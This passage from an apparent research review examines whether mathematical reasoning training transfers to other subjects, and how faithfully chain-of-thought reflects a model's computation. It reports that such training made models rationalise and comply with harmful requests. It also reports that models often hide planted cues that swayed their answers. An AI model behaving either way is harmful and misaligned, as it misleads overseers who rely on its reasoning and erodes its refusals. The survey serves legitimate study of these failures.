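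Some of the knowledge-intensive results may again reflect the form of the answers. Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with three possible answers. Random guessing would score about 33%, so neither score is a good measure of medical reasoning. Fino1-8B's fall from 64.2% to 48.4% on checking statements against tables is more informative.

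The two research teams reached different conclusions, but their results largely agree on which subjects benefit. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, RL on mathematics added 15.1 points in science and 10.9 in programming but only 2.6 on healthcare exams. GPQA-Diamond includes physics and chemistry problems that require calculation, so it is closer to mathematics than case law is. Neither team isolated what the subjects that gained have in common. A shared need for calculation would fit the results about as well as a general reasoning skill.

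### Why broad ability is not evidence of transfer

The strongest models do well in mathematics, programming, law and medicine, but this doesn't show that reasoning carries over from mathematics, because their developers train them on many domains at once. DeepSeek, for example, combines specialist models in different areas to make V4. A high score in medicine is evidence of transfer from mathematics only if the reasoning training left medicine out.

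The same problem affects smaller models. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.7% for its base model. The gain raises the model's index for transfer from mathematics, but DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples also included programming, so the model may have improved by learning from those examples directly.

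## What decides whether trained reasoning carries over?

Experiments on transfer often disagree because they differ in training length, the source of the traces and the starting model. These choices can matter as much as the choice between SFT and RL. A model that looks no better at science after one pass through a set of mathematical traces may be much better after eight. A model can also learn bad habits from traces that all end in right answers, and the same data can improve one model in a subject but make another model worse at it.

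### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, first reproduced Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT on mathematics transferred poorly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems, each with a correct long trace from Qwen3-32B. One pass through the data raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 44.3%, but it raised the GPQA-Diamond score by less than 3 points and lowered the IFEval score by almost 10.

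They then trained for eight passes, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way. These are averages over three runs:

| Updates | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Average GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 tokens |
| 20 | 24.3% | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 tokens |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 tokens |
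| 160 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 tokens |
| 320 | 61.3% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 tokens |
| 640 | 66.0% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 tokens |

Performance on science, programming and instruction-following was lowest a quarter of the way through the first pass. By then the model often failed to finish its responses. They averaged 23,300 tokens and the limit was 32,768, so many must have run out of room before giving an answer. On one geometry problem, the model after 40 updates reached an equation it couldn't manage, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it hit the limit. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but found the error by solving the problem a second way and corrected it.

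Some of the recovery therefore comes from learning to stop. That can't explain all of it, because the final scores in science and programming are far above those of the base model, whose responses were already short.

Repetition seems to matter more than the number of updates. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 updates with the same batch size, one going through 2,500 examples eight times and the other going through 20,000 examples once. The first run scored 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond and the second 46.8%. Overtraining lowered scores broadly, even in mathematics, only when the researchers doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes and never lowered the rate during training.

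With the full eight passes, SFT also beat RL. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO from the same base model, on the same problems and for the same number of updates, and the better of two versions scored 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. This is weak evidence against RL, because the GRPO run was probably a poor one. Its model reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% with RL on the same base model. The SFT model also had the advantage of learning from a larger model's solutions.

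The effects of longer RL are harder to predict outside mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted curves to the first 200 updates of two RL runs, then extended the runs to 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

### What the traces contain

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. One alternative used the same mathematics problems but deleted the teacher's reasoning, leaving only the short worked solution that followed it. Another used the same problems with solutions written by people, which were often brief and sometimes skipped steps. A third replaced the mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 19, for example, one answer is 4 × 7 − 9. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

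| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long traces | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, reasoning deleted | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown, long traces | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, low-quality solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

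Countdown involves no physics, chemistry or biology, so the gain of 9 points on GPQA-Diamond can't come from new facts. Ren and colleagues attribute it to procedures shown in the traces, such as trying an option, checking it and going back. Some of the gain may come from learning to give answers in a usable form, which almost any fine-tuning teaches a base model. Fine-tuning on mathematical solutions without reasoning also teaches this, and it added about 4 points. That leaves about 5 points for the procedures, and the gain on AIME is much too large for format to explain.

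The last row shows how a poor dataset can make SFT itself look incapable of transfer. But comparing it with the third row doesn't isolate dataset quality. A Qwen model wrote the solutions in the third row and people wrote those in the last, so the solutions also differed in how closely they resembled text the student would have written.

Programming traces worked about as well as mathematical ones. After the same training on 20,000 programming problems, the model scored 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, 66.9% on LiveCodeBench and 60.3% on AIME 2024. It was better at programming than the mathematics-trained model and a little worse at mathematics, but most of the benefit came with either kind of training.

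SFT on the same long mathematical traces also made all three models that Ren and colleagues tested much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Training on the same solutions with the reasoning deleted had a far smaller effect. The base models often refused briefly, whereas the trained models tended to begin with a warning, rationalise the request by supposing it had an educational purpose, and then help. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles and to treat refusal as one. Their evidence is a correlation between this rationalising and compliance, so it doesn't establish the mechanism.

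### When a lower loss gives a worse student

A developer might choose a teacher whose traces the student fits most closely. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that this can pick the wrong one. They took about 500,000 mathematics problems and collected a correct trace for each from two open-weight models, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then fine-tuned four students on each set. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

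| Student | R1's traces | gpt-oss-120b's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Training loss settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and about 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's, even though training on R1's traces led to lower scores. Neither training longer nor raising the limit on response length closed the gap in scores.

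The loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a long trace are easy to predict. The hard ones are decisive words that set the direction of the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces or "Thus" and "yields" in those of gpt-oss-120b. After training, Qwen3-8B's average loss on a selection of these words was similar for the two teachers, at 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss-120b. The overall averages differ mainly because R1's traces contain more routine text. Suppose routine tokens have a loss of 0.1. If 10% of tokens are decisive words with a loss of 1.5, the average is 0.24. If 30% are decisive words with a loss of 1.8, it is 0.61. A low loss can therefore mean that the traces contain little to learn per token.

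Li and colleagues then used a language model to label each step in the traces. Proposing a new idea accounted for 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's, while deductions from the current idea made up 62.0% and 74.6%. R1 followed one proposal with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. If each step depends only on the one before, R1's runs of proposals last $1/(1-0.53) \approx 2.1$ steps on average and gpt-oss-120b's about 1.5. Qwen3-8B learned this pattern of repeated proposals from R1's traces and sometimes returned to ideas it had already abandoned.

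Two further experiments support this explanation. Deleting a random tenth of the steps from every trace hurt students of gpt-oss-120b considerably but students of R1 only a little, and even raised some of the R1 students' scores, so many of R1's steps were evidently dispensable. The researchers also ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B's average rose from 57.4% to 59.6% when they trained it only on the half with the smallest share of such steps, and fell to 56.2% when they used the other half. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most from filtering, at 3.6 points.

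Trace length alone doesn't explain this. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 54.5%, perhaps because the longest traces belong to the hardest problems. Still, keyword filtering closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers for Qwen3-8B, so either the keywords are a crude measure of branching or the teachers differ in other important ways.

All five benchmarks were in mathematics, so the experiment tests transfer to harder problems in the same subject, not to other subjects. A small comparison by Ren and colleagues suggests that training on R1 traces can help in other subjects too. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on the same number of problems with traces from either Qwen3-32B or an R1 model. The version trained on R1 traces scored higher on both GPQA-Diamond (55.0% against 48.5%) and LiveCodeBench (42.1% against 31.0%). Exploration seems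 useful when the model follows each idea far enough to learn something from it.

### The student's size and earlier training

Small models gained much less from the same traces. Ren and colleagues gave four Qwen3 base models the full eight passes through the mathematics data:

| Parameters | AIME 2024, before and after | GPQA-Diamond, before and after | LiveCodeBench, before and after | Average GPQA response afterwards |
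|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7%, 5.0% | 14.3%, 9.4% | 9.1%, 7.0% | 28,200 tokens |
| 4 billion | 11.0%, 30.7% | 14.6%, 37.9% | 20.6%, 24.4% | 18,800 tokens |
| 8 billion | 12.0%, 47.7% | 37.5%, 48.5% | 29.1%, 31.0% | 14,000 tokens |
| 14 billion | 14.7%, 66.0% | 41.8%, 63.3% | 37.5%, 55.1% | 9,000 tokens |

The smallest model learned to write long responses but not when to end them. On a number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the length limit. Ren and colleagues compared how well the largest and smallest models predicted the training traces. The largest model's advantage was clearest on words that change the course of an argument, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait".

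Random guessing on GPQA-Diamond would give about 25%, so the smaller models' low scores must include many missing answers. Part of the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 14.6% to 37.9% therefore probably comes from answering more of the questions.

A model's size only roughly predicts what it can learn. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these Qwen models but weaker at mathematics, and the Countdown traces raised its MATH500 score by less than 1 point. Ren and colleagues infer that general procedures help only if a model already has the knowledge to apply them to. Longer training also did not restore every ability. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, rose from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond but ended at 42.3% on IFEval, below its starting score of 55.2%.

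The direction of the change can even depend on the starting model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* applied RL to Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems. It also fine-tuned both on the same set of traces from Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma before | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 56.1% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
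| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 49.6% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 4.1% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% | 52.6% |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.8% | 0.0% | 29.1% | 61.2% | 0.0% | 60.2% |

RL moved Gemma's and Qwen's scores in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics, although a few of those changes were smaller than a point. SFT lowered Gemma's score on all 14 and Qwen's on 10. One plausible reason Qwen's score fell on fewer tests is that it learned from a teacher in its own family, whose ways of solving problems were closer to its own. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family, because the Gemma model had already gone through instruction training and the Qwen model had not.

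Two examples show that a lower score can have different causes. One ToolUse problem asked for five facts about axolotls, which called for a single request to a search tool. The base Qwen model made the request and stopped. After RL, the model made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the test marked it wrong. In a HaluEval example, the model had to judge the claim that *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, with a note that *Arthur's Magazine* dates from the 1840s. The base model correctly flagged the claim as false, but the RL-trained model accepted it. Its verdict was in the right form, so the error was one of judgement.

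### How testing changes the result

Base scores differ between these studies because the test protocols differ. On GPQA-Diamond, scores for Qwen3-14B-Base range from 36.7% to 44.1%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports both the 36.7% and the 42.4% in the table above, but it used different sampling settings and a lower limit on response length for the 36.7%. The spread is much wider on ACPBench, where the model scored 10.7% in the experiment by Huan and colleagues and 54.3% in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. After RL, the two versions scored almost the same, 65.4% and 66.1%, so RL seems to add 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The smaller gain is more believable, because many of the base model's answers in Huan and colleagues' experiment were probably unusable.

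How a study handles long responses also matters. For IFEval, Ren and colleagues delete the model's reasoning before checking whether the answer follows the instructions. This may be one reason their SFT models lose less on this test than others do. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* limits responses to 4,096 tokens on ToolUse and on a science test where both SFT models scored 0.0%. A model that has learned to write traces of many thousands of tokens could easily reach that limit before answering.

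In *D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026), Qwen3-8B scored 43.0% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond with responses limited to about 8,200 tokens, but 31% of its responses contained no readable answer. Giving each of those a quarter of a point, as for a random guess, raises the score to 50.8%. Fine-tuning the model on about 5,000 examples of structured reasoning about practical matters, such as supply chains and office politics, raised the original score to 52.8%, or 53.9% with the same correction. Counting missing answers as guesses therefore reduces the apparent transfer to science from about 10 points to about 3.

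### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tries to explain why the same training might help on one task and hurt on another by looking at the strategies a model uses. The researchers took 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming and sampled 16 responses to each from Qwen3-14B-Base and from its RL-trained version. A language model then grouped the responses by their main idea, so solving a problem by algebra counted as a different strategy from searching through every case.

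RL reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, the base model used three routes and the RL-trained model used binary search every time. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses followed a route that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to that question. These routes aren't necessarily new, because 16 samples can miss a route that the base model rarely uses. If it uses a route 5% of the time, the chance of missing it is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%.

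These results led the researchers to a mathematical model with two stages. For a problem $x$, a language model first chooses a strategy $z$ and then produces an answer $y$:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

A model's chance of solving a problem is the probability that it chooses a given strategy times the probability that it carries that strategy out correctly, summed over all the strategies that work. Training on mathematics can change which strategies the model chooses on an unrelated task without changing how well it carries out each one.

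Suppose a new problem $x'$ resembles the training problems in how the model represents it. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favours most for such a problem and $\mathcal{M}$ the strategies that actually work on it. The main theorem gives the probability of choosing a working strategy after RL:

$$\pi_{RL}(\mathcal{M} \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M} \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')}$$

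Here $\pi_0$ is the base model. RL discards the strategies outside $\mathcal{S}$ and keeps the rest in their original proportions.

Suppose a base model uses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and only A and B solve the training problems. RL then removes C and divides the probabilities of A and B by their sum, 0.8. If only A works on a new task, the chance of using a working strategy rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If B and C work but A doesn't, the chance falls from 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, because B gains less than C loses.

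In this model, SFT instead keeps only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If every demonstration uses B, the student ends up choosing B every time, even though A also solves the training problems.

| Training | A | B | C | Right choice if the task needs A | Right choice if B or C works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RL that favours A and B | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
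| SFT on demonstrations of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SFT is therefore riskier than RL, since it does perfectly when the teacher's strategy suits the new task and fails completely otherwise. This fits Qwen's scores, where SFT beat RL on GPQA-Diamond but did far worse on LiveCodeBench and ToolUse.

The example describes training carried to its limit. Before that, only part of the change carries over to the new problem, depending on its similarity to the training problems. With a single training problem and a similarity of 0.5, training that multiplies the odds of A over C by 100 on that problem multiplies them by 10 on the new one, since $100^{0.5} = 10$.

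The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the model's representations of problems stay fixed during training and that those of different training problems don't overlap at all. It also assumes that RL uses a KL penalty that is tiny but not zero. With no penalty, the model would settle on whichever working strategy it had originally preferred on the training problems, and would end up about as narrow as after SFT. Huan and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. In practice, nobody can list a real model's strategies in advance or say which of them a legal question needs, so the theorem can explain a gain or a loss afterwards but can't yet predict either.

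### Problems gained and lost

The same reasoning explains how RL can widen the range of problems a model solves in one area and narrow it in another. In the example, the chance of choosing C at least once in 16 attempts falls from 97% to zero, so the model can no longer solve a problem that only C solves. Now suppose another problem needs a strategy that the base model chooses once in 1,000 attempts, and that this is one of the strategies training favours, which have a total probability of 0.01. RL raises the rare strategy's probability to 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, and the chance of choosing it at least once in 16 attempts rises from 1.6% to 81%. A count of solved problems would probably rise too, although the model has gained no new strategy.

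Yue and colleagues had found that RL usually narrows coverage when a model gets many attempts. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base with 1,024 attempts are more mixed:

| Test | Base model | RL on mathematics | RL on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

The AIME differences between the base model and the mathematics-trained model come from four problems. On the 2024 papers, the base model solved one problem three times and another once in 1,024 attempts, and the trained model solved neither. On the 2025 papers, the trained model solved one problem 24 times and another once, and the base model solved neither. Three of the four differences involve three or fewer successes, so chance could account for them.

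In the programming results, the model got worse at one problem by more than chance can explain. The task was to add up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL on mathematics and code, every program it wrote was too slow. The same training raised the number of successes on another problem, about switching on lamps, from 0 to 74. Overall, it raised the share of CodeContests problems solved in a single attempt from 19.7% to 31.6%.

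### Skills that carry over from one subject to another

A model can choose a good strategy and still make mistakes in carrying it out. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) divide problem solving into five skills: calculating, listing all the cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. To find the top speed of a block on a spring, for instance, a solver recalls that energy is conserved, follows the block's motion, calculates the speed and checks the units. They wrote or collected questions that each depend mainly on one skill, and used them to compare Qwen3 models trained on mathematics.

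The RL-trained models kept a fairly even profile across the five skills in both mathematics and physics. The SFT models were less even, often doing very well at calculation or error-checking but falling below the base model at skills such as simulation and listing cases. Performance in a subject that relies on those weaker skills could therefore fall even while mathematics scores rise. Neither kind of training transferred well to tasks that need little reasoning.

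The strength in error-checking may partly reflect style, because a model got credit on those questions only if it answered correctly and stated its self-check explicitly. This favours models that have learned to write "wait" and "let me check". The 14-billion-parameter models also follow the setup of Huan and colleagues, so the SFT version may have been trained too briefly for its performance to even out across skills.

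A study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning approached the question from the other side, by training on puzzles and testing on mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, used a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters that had already had instruction training. They added SFT and then RL on puzzles in which the solver must satisfy a set of constraints, with no mathematics problems in either stage. The table shows how many problems from a very hard mathematics benchmark the model solved within 32 attempts:

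| Stage | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After SFT on puzzles | 23% |
| After ordinary RL on puzzles | 29% |
| After RL with a bonus for novelty | 36% |

To see what had changed, they sorted the steps in the model's chains of thought into nine types. SFT introduced a range of useful steps, and RL combined them into longer sequences of computing and verifying. But RL also made the model less likely to propose a hypothesis or backtrack, much as it reduced the number of routes in Qwen3-14B.

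The bonus was meant to counter this by giving extra reward to correct responses to which a reference copy of the model assigned low probability, as measured by perplexity. This kept unusual solutions from disappearing. The model began to backtrack again, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary RL.

This model had probably already seen plenty of mathematics in its earlier training. The puzzles seem to have added practice in reasoning steps that mathematics also needs, which is similar to what Ren and colleagues saw with Countdown.

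## How can one test whether written reasoning reflects the computation?

Nobody can yet read a large model's full computation, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness, which is how well the written steps reflect the way the model reaches its answer. Most tests measure either reliance (whether changing the steps changes the answer) or disclosure (whether the steps mention what influenced the answer). *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) follows earlier work in distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the steps look to a reader. Better answers after training don't show that the steps have become more faithful.

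Written steps can be plausible, determine the answer, or disclose what influenced it without doing all three. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a question that involves an electrical path. After they added a hint pointing to a different option, the model treated the path as a physical one that had to stay unobstructed, and it never mentioned the hint. These steps don't disclose the hint, but the answer still relies on them if replacing them would change it. A model can also settle on an answer first and then write a flawless textbook solution, in which case the steps are plausible but the answer doesn't rely on them.

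### Editing the steps

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that change a chain of thought and then look at the answer. Cutting the chain short and inserting a mistake both check whether the model had settled on its answer before writing the steps, while rewording and dots look for hidden information and hidden computation. Each test has a blind spot:

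| Change to the chain | Warning sign | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Same answer | The model may redo the missing steps internally |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Same answer | The model may notice the mistake and correct it |
| Reword it | Lower accuracy, which could mean that the wording carries hidden information | Information in the choice and order of the steps survives |
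| Replace it with dots | Accuracy as high as with steps, which could mean that the model computes silently | The model may compute silently during words but not during dots |

The experimenters ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its written steps, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered step.

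The table shows five of the eight sets. A score of 0.44 means that the shortened chain led to a different answer about 44% of the time, averaged over all the places where the chain could stop. The last column gives the equivalent score for chains with inserted mistakes.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Score, cut short | Score, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
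| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its steps most where it did worst without them. But on LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer without raising accuracy much.

The other two tests gave no evidence that the written reasoning was unfaithful. Dots did not improve accuracy, as in the 2022 test on LaMDA, and rewording made almost no difference. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets, writing steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. They acknowledge that they could not check any of the tests against the model's real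 reasoning, because they had no independent view of it.

### Reliance and accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, question the comparison of models by size because it relies on the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without steps. A weak model that always picks option A scores 100% on this measure, which makes its steps look useless even though the score comes from a bias toward one letter.

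To correct for this, they divided the measure by how often the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The model that always picks A then scores 1/1 = 1. Suppose a strong model gives the same answer with and without steps 80% of the time, and picks the same option wherever it appears in the list. With four options, its letter stays the same by chance a quarter of the time, so it scores 0.8/0.25 = 3.2.

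Across three families of open-weight models, the corrected measure rose closely with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Bentham and colleagues conclude that it may mostly measure accuracy. However, the correction may create part of this link, because accurate models are the ones that keep choosing the same content when the answer letters are shuffled. The uncorrected measure had almost no correlation with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.025$). The more basic objection still holds. A model that can answer an easy question directly will give the same answer with or without steps, so getting the same answer is weak evidence about whether the steps describe what it did.

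Whether the model's answer is correct also complicates attempts to detect individual unfaithful chains. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic tests with human labels using AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Flagging every wrong answer scored 0.696, and no purpose-built measure beat this. Only a language model acting as a judge did better, at 0.782. Of the unfaithful chains, 69% ended in wrong answers, and among wrong answers no purpose-built measure detectably beat guessing. The human labellers couldn't see the model's computation, so their labels may partly reflect how plausible the steps looked.

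### Models that repair their own steps

An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret in a reasoning model, because the model may read an inserted mistake and correct it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took problems that every model had solved, altered each model's own chain at one of five points, and sampled eight continuations. The models usually still reached the right answer in most of the eight, though results were worse for the smallest model and for early alterations.

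One problem asks for a two-digit number that meets a condition when a 5 is placed in front of it. When experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9 into a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning, the model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and restated the condition correctly. When they inserted a Wikipedia passage about slavery, the model wrote that it was unrelated to the problem and returned to the number. A test based only on the final answer would have classed both chains as ignored, although the model responded directly to the inserted text.

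A model can write "Wait" without having found an error. One model wrote it after a correct step from another model, then decided that the step was right. The word may partly be a response to the other model's unfamiliar style.

Rewording did the most consistent damage, unlike in the 2023 test. Von Recum and colleagues found a simpler explanation than a hidden code. The reworded chains expressed doubt less often, and the models continued in the same confident style. Doubt normally appeared in about 15% of sentences, but in only about 8% of those written after rewording. In a separate test on logic problems, adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the start of a chain raised by 20.5 percentage points the share of problems on which most continuations were right. So the style of the steps can affect the answer without secretly encoding it.

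Repairs also make the reasoning longer. QwQ-32B wrote 167% more than in its original solution when its chain contained a Wikipedia passage, and 16% more when it contained a wrong step. A faithfulness test for reasoning models therefore needs to cover the continuation and its length as well as the answer.

Cutting chains short has a similar problem. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, stopped four reasoning models partway through correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH500 problems and made them answer. On average, the models still answered correctly without the last 61 to 93% of their steps. This share was lower on harder problems. For DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it fell from 73% on the easiest level of MATH500 to 46% on the hardest.

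The shortened text may not have contained the solution, however. On MATH500, Qwen3-30B could do without 91% of its steps, but GPT-4o-mini, given the same partial chains, could do without only 31%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style, but it may also have been finishing the calculation internally.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The model typically moved from passing guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step, and later steps left that answer unchanged. Stopping the reasoning at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The researchers call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that these steps have no effect on the answer. But a real check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged,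 so the later steps could still be a faithful record of checking.

### Planting a cue

A different test checks whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer. The experimenter adds a cue, confirms that it changes the answer, and checks whether the steps mention it. Lanham and colleagues describe an early version, also from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues put a bias into the worked examples in the prompt. For instance, the right option might have the same letter in every example. The model's answers followed the bias, but its steps gave other reasons. Researchers later applied the same idea to reasoning models.

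Zaman and Srivastava repeated this kind of test with three cues: a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours an option, metadata containing an answer, and black squares next to the suggested option. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, about 80% or more of the chains that followed a cue failed to disclose it. They then replaced those chains with dots to see whether the answers had relied on them. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 OpenBookQA questions:

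| Cue | Answers that switched to the suggested option | Chains that didn't disclose the cue | Of these, answers that changed with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 84 | 55 | 31 (56%) |
| Metadata | 156 | 147 | 36 of 146 tested (25%) |
| Black squares | 65 | 65 | 47 (72%) |

In many cases where the model did not disclose the cue, its answer therefore depended on the written steps. But the result varied with the questions. On StrategyQA, the same model's answers changed in only 13 of 110 cases with the professor cue and in none of 160 with the metadata cue.

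The cue may influence the answer through the steps without appearing in them. To measure this, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the suggested answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the cue and the chain the model writes for it. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)]$$

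$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)]$$

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 5% with the original question and chain. Adding the cue to the question but keeping the original chain raises it to 25%. Keeping the original question but using the chain written with the cue present raises it to 45%. The direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so most of the cue's influence comes through reasoning steps that never mention it.

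With the professor cue, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three smaller models. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata cue, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black-squares cue. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that fail the disclosure test are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a good argument against treating disclosure as the whole of faithfulness, but someone checking the steps for improper influences still wouldn't learn about the professor.

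Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would disclose the cue. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor cue, this chance approached 90% at $k = 16$. But a model that discloses the cue in only 10% of its chains would reach $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%$, and a user normally sees one chain.

Disclosure is also hard to score. The judge, a language model, agreed with people on 80% of a sample of 100 chains, but only 36% of the chains it marked as disclosing the cue did so, and it found only 31% of those that did. The main results held when the researchers kept only chains without any words from the cue, but they couldn't run part of this check on Qwen3-32B because all its OpenBookQA chains under the professor cue contained such words. The 55 chains in the first row therefore seem to mention the cue, though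 the judge did not mark them as admitting that it affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports faithfulness rates from 69.7% to 82.6% for one set of chains, depending on how strict the classifier is.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

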